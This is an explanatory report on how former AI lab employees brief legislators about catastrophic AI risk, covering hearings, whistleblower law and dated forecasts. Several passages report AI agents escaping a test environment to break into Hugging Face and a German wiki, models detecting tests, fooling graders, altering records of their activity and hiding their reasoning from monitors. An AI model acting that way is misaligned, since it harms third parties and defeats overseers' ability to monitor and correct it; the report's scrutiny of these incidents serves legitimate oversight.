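# How former AI lab staff try to influence legislators on AI risk and jobs, and whether it works

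## Who leaves AI labs and how they reach lawmakers

On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI had included forecasting the future of AI, spoke to a US Senate subcommittee for five minutes about why he had resigned and where he thought the industry was heading. Five days later he testified again to the New York City Council, alongside Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic four weeks earlier, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June.

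*Frontier labs* are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A *former insider* is someone who used to work at a frontier lab or sit on its board and now speaks independently of it. Since about 2023, a small number of former insiders have been taking their concerns to legislators. Some of these concerns are about jobs, but most are about *catastrophic risk*, the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

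Two more terms come up in nearly everything they say. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task; Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, added that it would be faster and cheaper than they are. *Automated AI research* means AI systems developing the next AI systems with little human labour. Kokotajlo told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence through automated research. The worry is a feedback loop in which better systems do the research faster and the people nominally in charge understand less and less of it. Witnesses in 2024 spoke mostly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so predicted dates for the two are not interchangeable.

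### The people

| Person | Employer and role | Left | Since leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, vice-president and engineering fellow | May 2023 | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto; Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI, board member from 2021 | November 2023 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University: director of strategy in 2024, interim executive director from 2025 |
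| William Saunders | OpenAI, member of technical staff | February 2024 | Senate witness, September 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, forecasting and governance research | April 2024 | Executive director, AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, safety researcher | April 2024 (dismissed) | Founded an investment fund, Situational Awareness |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs |
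| Steven Adler | OpenAI, led tests for dangerous capabilities | November 2024 | Writes independently on AI safety |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, research scientist | June 2026 | New York City Council witness, October 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic, pretraining researcher | September 2026 | New York City Council witness, October 2026 |

The former insiders who reach lawmakers are a mixed group. Toner oversaw the people who built models but never built them herself, and she left the board after it tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Hinton's inside knowledge is the oldest. Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in how AI develops. They are also not a representative sample of everyone who leaves. Staff who leave content, or for a better salary elsewhere, have no reason to seek out a senator, and committees have little reason to call them, so the number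 of worried witnesses cannot show what share of lab staff is worried.

Press accounts disagree about Coxon's job, but in his resignation post of 8 September he wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns its general abilities from enormous quantities of data, so Coxon was working on making models more capable. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) describes him as a former safety researcher, but there is no reason to prefer that label to his own description.

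*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, reports that Coxon did three years of research "at both" OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning three years in total. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*), which leaves more than two and a half years at OpenAI if there was no gap between the jobs. He can therefore speak with authority about how the two labs train models, but with less about what their safety teams do, and his impressions of Anthropic's culture rest on a short stay. He also told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and that he still holds equity in OpenAI. His remark that he no longer gains from a high valuation of Anthropic is fair, but he still has a financial stake in the industry.

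### What they saw and what they predict

Former insiders can tell legislators things that almost nobody else can about a lab's internal practices, the behaviour of its models and the opinions of its staff. Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that for long periods employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. Insiders also see how models behave before the public has used them, or when researchers use them in ways the public has not. Coxon told Mills that models recognising when someone is testing them had become a daily part of the work. Coxon also told ABC News that conversations about the big risks came up a couple of times a week wherever one sat in the company, and more often in recent months.

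Forecasts by former lab staff should be judged on the forecaster's reasoning and past accuracy, and an employment history is a weak substitute for either. Saunders said in 2024 that AGI was plausible in as little as three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, according to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). Working in a lab may well improve a person's judgement on such questions, but nobody there has observed an AI takeover, so they cannot report on one firsthand.

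In practice, former staff mix first-hand evidence with their own forecasts and judgments, often in one sentence. In the most widely quoted line of his post, Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. This is first-hand evidence of what his colleagues believe, though it comes from one man's conversations and not from a survey. It is also a forecast, which could turn out wrong even if every colleague sincerely held it. Coxon also stated flatly that neither company is acting responsibly. When Axios asked for particulars, he said he had *not* seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would do later. "Not acting responsibly" is therefore his judgment on taking part in the race at all, and a legislator would be wrong to treat it as an allegation of specific misconduct.

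First-hand knowledge also goes out of date, some kinds faster than others. Knowledge of an unreleased model is very valuable for a few months, until the company releases or replaces the model. Knowledge of security and review procedures lasts until the company changes them, and someone outside the company may not learn of the change. An account of a particular event, such as Turner's failed attempt to amend Google's contract with the Pentagon, keeps its value as history.

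When Kokotajlo testified to senators in September 2026, he had been out of OpenAI for almost two and a half years and spoke as a well-informed outsider. To show how heavily OpenAI's researchers now depend on AI, he quoted a published statement by Dan Selsam, who works there. He also discussed an incident from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He was appropriately cautious, saying that the agents had "apparently" been through some alignment training (training meant to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend). Saunders was already in a similar position seven months after resigning. To show how quickly OpenAI was moving, he pointed to a model the company had just announced to the public.

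### The channels

A *briefing*, broadly, is any direct attempt to inform a legislator or an aide, in public testimony or a private meeting. Invited testimony is the most visible form. A committee chooses its witnesses, who each submit a written statement, give a short talk and then take questions from members. Former insiders rarely testify alone. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026), the official page for the September hearing, lists as witnesses the heads of two organisations that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, as well as a law professor and an executive from Dragos, a security firm. An invitation has no legal force. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, said Altman had declined his invitation.

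The New York City Council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, a step Gioino calls rare for that body, while Coxon came voluntarily. Confidentiality agreements usually exempt legally compelled testimony, so a subpoena can protect a witness who is willing to talk. It does not guarantee attendance, however. SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena from the council but was not expected to send anyone, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current and former staff to come forward confidentially, which gives people who cannot risk appearing a way to contribute.

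Private briefings leave much less of a record. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported beforehand that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged one for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, with Hinton among the speakers. Members can ask naive questions in private, and speakers can be franker. But without a transcript, it is much harder to work out afterwards whether the briefing changed a vote.

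Other channels reach legislators indirectly. Former insiders sign open letters and post on social media; Coxon's resignation thread had more than 115 million views within two days. They also publish *scenarios*, which are dated, detailed stories of one way the future could go, meant to make a forecast concrete. People in Washington read both Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's group also runs tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves and work through a crisis turn by turn. Making the president's decisions for an afternoon is quite different from reading a memo, but whether any effect on officials lasts is an open question.

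Finally, some leave a lab and join the government. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Jade Leung went from OpenAI's governance team to the UK AI Safety Institute. People in these posts can no longer speak independently, but they get to write the advice that others can only lobby for.

Hearings attract press coverage, but they come early in a bill's life, and many have no bill attached. In Congress, a member introduces a bill, and others may cosponsor it. The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and whether it gets a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills die in committee, so a former insider who wins over one chair may achieve more than one who impresses thirty ordinary members. The House and Senate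 must pass identical text, and opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and a two-thirds vote in both chambers overrides a veto. Bills unfinished when a two-year Congress ends must start again. State legislatures follow a similar process, with a governor in the president's role, while New York City's council has a single chamber and a mayor.

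### What departing staff may say

Two kinds of contract terms limit what former insiders can say. Confidentiality terms forbid disclosing the company's information, such as model designs or unpublished test results, and trade-secret law protects some of the same information even without a contract. Non-disparagement terms forbid criticism, even when it draws only on public facts. A former researcher bound only by confidentiality can say that AI may kill everyone by 2030, but may risk a lawsuit by describing the test result that led to the fear. The law therefore most restricts the first-hand detail that makes former insiders more useful to legislators than other forecasters.

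The law does protect some disclosures. Securities rules bar companies from impeding reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. These protections help someone who has seen a crime, but they help much less with dangers that no statute yet covers, which include most of what worries former insiders.

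In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticise the company and to keep that agreement secret. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, though he said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days Altman apologised publicly, and OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, but their confidentiality obligations still applied.

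The episode brought former insiders and legislators together on a question of procedure, well before most legislators had a view on superintelligence. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the "Right to Warn" letter. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported that they wanted labs to let staff raise concerns about risk internally and in public without fear of retaliation. Specifically, the signatories asked labs to give up non-disparagement terms that cover risk, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risk after other routes have failed. The last request is demanding, because companies have legitimate secrets, some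 of them dangerous in the wrong hands, and an employee who decides alone that the other routes have failed may be wrong. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public, which gave companies worried about their secrets a reason to create such a process.

In July 2024, a group of senators asked OpenAI in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, whether it followed the non-retaliation policies it required of its suppliers. The same month, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked Altman how OpenAI had changed its agreements and demanded documents as proof, according to the Press Herald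 (2024).

Grassley then introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would bar employers from retaliating against current or former workers who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The last category matters most here because it would cover hazards that are not illegal. The bill would protect reports made to regulators, to Congress, or within the company. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employment agreements could not waive those rights. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It will lapse when the present Congress ends at the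 start of January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details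 from what he shared.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they sent him 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why it was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and urged it to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

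OpenAI had by then reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. The lawmakers acknowledged the company's position that it had acted because of rules on sensitive information. The researchers maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside. The disappearing messages don't show whether they did, since a leaker would use them but many careful people also use them by default, and they leave little for an investigator to check. Aschenbrenner's departure in 2024 led to a similar dispute. He said that OpenAI dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers for comment, and that he had removed the sensitive material first. The company regarded it as a leak.

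Casar had some reason not to rely on OpenAI for the facts. He first wrote to Altman about the July incidents on 10 August, and OpenAI answered on 31 August. Two days later, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), he called the answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs he wanted. The October letter added a more damaging complaint, that the August answer had left out warnings from two OpenAI employees. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that the two had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

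## What former insiders have told legislatures

Casar had to piece together what OpenAI's staff had warned about from the company's letters and newspaper reports. In a hearing, legislators can ask former lab staff about such warnings directly and get their answers on the public record. Former insiders featured prominently in three hearings, two in the US Senate and one in New York.

### The Senate, September 2024

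*Oversight of AI* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's page for a subcommittee hearing on 17 September 2024, lists four witnesses: Saunders and Toner, both formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, presided, and Hawley was the senior Republican. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Hawley explained the panel's appeal by saying that the executives who had testified before always seemed to have a financial interest in their own predictions, and that these witnesses had less of one.

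In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) drew on his three years at OpenAI. He described security holes that he said hundreds of engineers could have exploited. He had also belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work out how people could control systems smarter than themselves. He said the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources, and that the team no longer existed. When Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded safety or speed, Saunders answered that OpenAI's goal of "maintaining research velocity" made it reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. He also said the company often gave customers a release date before settling how much safety work to do.

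Some of Saunders's evidence came from OpenAI's public announcement of o1, a model it had released a few days earlier. He told the senators that OpenAI had jumped from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. According to the announcement, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored at the 49th percentile under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and it passed the gold-medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000. An OpenAI system did reach gold under the 50-submission limit the following summer. Saunders was right that the models were improving, but his gold-medal claim was about a year early, and any senator's aide could have caught the discrepancy by checking the announcement.

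Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, argued that insiders and outsiders disagreed most about AGI. Policymakers often took it for science fiction or marketing, while many scientists at the labs thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare. She also wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her how fragile internal guardrails are "when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she cited an example already reported in the press, in which Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to coordinate safety between Microsoft and OpenAI. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time and may well have known more, but she told Hawley that she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality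 obligations allowed.

Hawley then read out Altman's earlier assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tests its systems extensively, brings in outside experts and monitors the results, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company could accurately be described that way, but that the real questions were how much testing is enough, who decides, and under what incentives. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended entirely on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat milder ones if they were wrong. Her criticism therefore rested partly on a forecast, which witnesses in her position seldom admit.

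The two agreed on most remedies. Toner proposed six:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
- public funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe
- independent audits, possibly with a federal body to license the auditors
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical staff in government
- clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm

Saunders wanted outside tests before and after release, with the results shared, and a named government contact for worried staff. He also favoured requirements that would apply only once tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. Both witnesses praised a framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley had already drafted, which included licensing and an independent oversight body. Their testimony strengthened the senators' case for that existing plan.

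Most of the senators' questions were about other subjects. Amy Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and about election deepfakes. Marsha Blackburn asked about Meta's use of personal data, and John Kennedy asked why existing tort and contract law were not enough. Dick Durbin wondered how a government could regulate an industry it did not understand. Blumenthal asked about the arrival of human-level AI only at the end, and told the witnesses they did not have to answer. Saunders said there was at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, an estimate that was not in his written statement. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence.

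Nobody from OpenAI was on the panel to reply, so Altman's earlier testimony had to serve as the company's answer. Toner returned to Congress in 2025 to discuss trade secrets and competition. Her statement, CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, lists her six years of policy research first and her OpenAI board role second. By then she was appearing mainly as an analyst, which is probably the usual path for a former insider who keeps testifying.

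### The Senate, September 2026

Two years later Hawley chaired a subcommittee on disaster management and was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. In a letter that Mills obtained, he told Altman that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI". The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that he gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The subcommittee held its hearing the day before the deadline.

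In his five minutes, Kokotajlo said that AI already writes almost all the code at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the labs are starting to train it to do the rest of the research. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, he said, and a lab that had automated its research would run swarms hundreds of times larger. Its human staff would resemble a company's board of directors, relying on explanations that AI systems had written for them. If those systems pursued goals of their own, he argued, the staff might not notice.

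He gave three reasons for expecting the staff to miss it. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers, but he said this period was ending. Models are also becoming better than people at hacking, and have already tried to fool grading systems and alter records of their own activity.

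Later evidence supports two parts of this. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had given that figure in a securities filing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Neither finding shows that an automated lab would lose control of its systems. That depends on how well alignment and monitoring methods improve in the meantime. Kokotajlo's judgement on that point was that the field is "more like psychology than engineering".

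His first proposal was much more transparency. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, with six days on the premises, although there had been several rogue swarms and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Chris Painter of METR sat on the same panel, so senators could check the claim about access with him. OpenAI has since partly adopted this proposal. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, who publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

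Kokotajlo also wanted the labs to use less of their *compute*, or processing power, on trying to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote around half of their compute to research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices. The proposed cap is specific, but it limits the share of compute used for research, not the amount. If a lab's total compute doubled every year, 10% of it would exceed today's 50% in a little over two years. A lab could also relabel research as product development, since training a model for customers teaches its staff how to build the next one. A regulator would therefore need the transparency from his other proposal to enforce this one. Kokotajlo suggested judging success by whether the labs' measured progress towards automated research slowed.

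The chairman, Hawley, was more interested in liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he pitched a forthcoming bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes the standard he wants as product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for defective goods. Liu quotes Hawley's plain-language version as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, answered that existing laws might already offer some options. Senators also disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Toner had told the 2024 panel that this argument was much weaker than it seemed.

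Liability suits a case like Hugging Face, which had an identifiable victim and damage that a court could price. It is less suited to Kokotajlo's main worry, a catastrophe that kills millions of people, because no company could pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company weigh all of it in advance. Hawley's bill and Kokotajlo's proposals therefore address different dangers, and a senator could consistently support both.

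Altman was absent from the hearing, so OpenAI's position here comes from its response to a lawsuit. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the break-in violated the state's computer-access law. The group asked for an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

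### New York City, October 2026

At the New York hearing, all 51 council members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022 to consider a package of AI bills. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner spoke first. Kokotajlo repeated much of what he had told the Senate and added that OpenAI had taken days to find out what its agents had done.

Coxon told the council that on the current path he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" to AI, and that this could end in human extinction. He did not say how likely extinction was. Most of his reasons concerned the companies' working habits. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes him saying that the companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", which is fine for a photo-sharing app. According to Gioino, Coxon was trying to "automate" himself by the end of his time at Anthropic, and he said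 that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore".

Turner gave the most concrete account of the day. He said that Google had agreed a contract with the Pentagon "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", and that he had tried to change it from the inside. He sent 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter. Gioino quotes Turner as saying that they "never finished evaluating it", and Google signed in the meantime. Turner can testify to what he sent and what he heard back, but only Google's executives could give first-hand evidence of why Google signed when it did and whether they would have adopted any of the 25 pages. Google and the Pentagon hold the document that contains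 the terms.

Turner's estimate of "roughly one in three" for an AI takeover is well below Coxon's, although the two may not have been estimating the same event. People could lose control of AI without a takeover, by gradually handing it one decision after another. A councillor could reasonably conclude from the figures that two well-placed people think the danger is enormous, but nothing more precise than that.

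Unlike the Senate panels, this hearing also heard from the companies. Chen lists Logan Graham, who runs the team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in its models; Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI; Shane Cahill of Meta; and Alice Friend of Google. They told members that their systems already improve daily life and that safety is a priority. When Speaker Menin asked how likely a catastrophe was, none of the four companies could quantify the worst case, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy group that also testified, reported afterwards that none of them could confirm it had liability insurance against a catastrophe.

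Declining to give a number is defensible because, as Toner told the Senate in 2024, there is no agreed method for calculating the risk. The former insiders' figures are personal judgements for the same reason. Declining is harder for Anthropic to defend, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a number. Toner's written testimony quotes him putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. Insurance is a more practical question, because a company either has a policy or doesn't, and a legislator can follow up by letter.

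Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog over city government, asked the companies which single guardrail they would resist hardest, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). Companies often say they welcome regulation in general, but from an honest answer the council would have learned which rules they expected to burden them.

BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) records a hearing of just over ten hours, with 106 speakers and 830 turns of speech. The three former insiders made up less than 3% of the speakers. They almost certainly had more than 3% of the time, because members question an invited panel and the average speaker had less than six minutes. Still, council members, the companies, city officials, advocacy groups and residents spoke for most of the hearing.

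### What kinds of claims they made

The table sorts the main claims from the three hearings by the kind of evidence behind them. A few claims fit more than one category, so the table lists them under the kind of evidence the witness offered.

| Kind of claim | Witness | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand observation | Saunders | Hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen its best models | OpenAI's security records |
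| First-hand observation | Saunders | OpenAI set release dates first and fitted safety work around them | Internal schedules; other staff |
| First-hand observation | Coxon | Lab staff no longer check AI-written code carefully | An audit of code reviews |
| First-hand observation | Turner | Google signed with the Pentagon before finishing its review of his safeguards | Dated emails; the two executives |
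| Published material | Toner | Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | Records at both companies |
| Published material | Saunders | o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | OpenAI's published evaluation |
| Published material | Kokotajlo | METR had six days on site and could examine one incident | METR, which was on the same panel |
| Published material | Kokotajlo | OpenAI and Anthropic spend about half their compute on research | Company accounts |
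| Forecast | Saunders | At least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within three years | Partly, by September 2027 |
| Forecast | Kokotajlo | About a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Partly, after 2028 |
| Forecast | Coxon | Humanity will more likely than not lose control | No date given |
| Forecast | Turner | Roughly a one-in-three chance of AI takeover | No date given |
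| Policy opinion | Toner, Saunders | Congress should require transparency and outside testing | Only its effects, once in force |
| Policy opinion | Kokotajlo | Labs should cut research to about 10% of compute | Only its effects, once in force |

Witnesses differ in how much they rely on first-hand observation, published material and forecasts. Saunders relied most on what he had seen. Kokotajlo's Senate statement contained almost no first-hand observation beyond his reasons for resigning, and consisted mostly of published material and forecasts based on it. This does not imply that it was inaccurate, since published claims are the easiest for a committee to verify. Turner and Coxon, who had left their labs more recently, gave first-hand evidence in New York, but the press concentrated on their forecasts.

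The forecasts are hard to check, even the dated ones. If nothing catastrophically dangerous exists by September 2027, that won't prove Saunders's 10% estimate wrong, because it allowed up to a 90% chance of that outcome. The first-hand claims can be checked in principle, but the proof is almost always inside a company. Documents therefore offer the best chance of confirming a former insider's testimony, and a subpoena for them would often be more useful than another witness. For instance, Saunders's account of the security holes is specific enough that a committee could request the relevant access logs by date.

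### Private briefings and other countries

According to Stan, Senator Sanders planned a one-hour private briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2026 with three speakers: Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Only Hinton had worked at a frontier lab. Axios reported that the topics would include a pause in AI development. These reports came out before the briefing, so they do not show which senators came or what they asked.

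Sanders deliberately invited nobody from the labs. At the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023, technology executives had told members which rules they could accept. Stan describes Sanders's speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written, which is fair if it refers to money. But Tegmark's organisation has a cause to advance, and Sanders had already urged three AI chief executives to stop building. Senators who attended would have heard one side of the argument about a pause, while those at the 2023 forums heard a good deal from the other.

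One-to-one meetings leave even less of a public record. American lobbying law requires registered lobbyists to disclose which chamber of Congress they contacted, but not which members, and a researcher who does not count as a lobbyist does not have to disclose anything. An outsider can therefore learn what happened in a meeting between Kokotajlo and a member of Congress only if one of them describes it. The European Parliament is stricter and has required its members since 2023 to publish their scheduled meetings with interest groups.

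The three hearings are also poor guides to how former insiders influence other parliaments. In Britain and Canada the government usually controls the lower house, so anyone who wants a law passed has good reason to go to ministers and their advisers before going to a parliamentary committee. Hinton told the BBC in 2024 that people in Downing Street had consulted him. In the European Union, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, and OpenAI has used that procedure for an episode in which its agents took over a German wiki, according to Stan. European officials can therefore get from companies some of the facts that American senators have had to get from witnesses. But companies can report only the incidents they know about, and OpenAI's own monitoring missed the wiki incident, which two outside researchers found by searching the internet.

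### Do these warnings crowd out present harms?

Some people who want strict AI laws were unhappy with the New York hearing. DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for members of the public who wished to testify, objected that the Speaker had called the hearing after industry leaders warned of extinction "in the distant future". It argued that AI was already harming New Yorkers and suggested that they speak about police facial recognition, electricity bills driven up by data centres, and software that sets prices by watching customers. On this view, warnings about extinction use up a council's limited time and attention, and they flatter the companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world.

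EPIC made a milder version of the case. Its counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, urged the council to address harms already affecting New Yorkers. EPIC did not dismiss the former insiders, and in its account of the hearing it treats their complaints about careless testing as a further reason to act. EPIC's link to her testimony opens the video almost nine hours in, when the insiders' remarks had already been in the news for much of the day. The Associated Press, Fortune and The Next Web all led their reports with the former insiders. If the insiders crowded out other speakers, this happened more in the news coverage and the speaking order than in the hearing room, where dozens of other people spoke.

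Harris, who worked on bias, deepfakes and harm to children, had offered a reply two years earlier. He told the 2024 hearing about conferences at Berkeley where he was surrounded by researchers trying to stop AI from eliminating humanity. Hendrix records that he found "almost no disagreement" with them on policy. He and the researchers all wanted liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-generated content. Toner made the same argument for her six measures. The 2024 hearing gives Harris and Toner some support, because senators who had just heard about extinction asked mostly about elections, privacy and children. But half the panel specialised in present harms, and a committee that invited only people worried about superintelligence would probably have a different discussion.

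The reply also works better for some policies than for others. An audit requirement can catch a biased hiring tool as well as a model that helps with biological weapons, and whistleblower protection covers staff who report either. But Kokotajlo's proposed cut in research compute, which targets automated research, and a ban on facial recognition each address only one camp's concerns, so the two camps compete for a legislature's time on proposals like these. The order of witnesses in New York suggests that former insiders currently have the advantage, at least in the first few hours of a hearing.

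## Published forecasts and how they have scored

Former insiders' longer publications are easier to check than the forecasts they gave in hearings. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) contain dated predictions about revenue, test scores, computing power and politics, and enough of those dates have passed to assess how accurate the predictions have been so far.

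### The main forecasts

Kokotajlo had already used this format in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years of AI that he posted in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. He correctly predicted that models would improve by writing out their reasoning, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo was clearly wrong to expect AI propaganda to do a lot of damage to public debate. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes his later admission that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". There is also a selection effect, because many people speculated about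 AI in 2021 and hardly anyone now rereads the ones who got it wrong.

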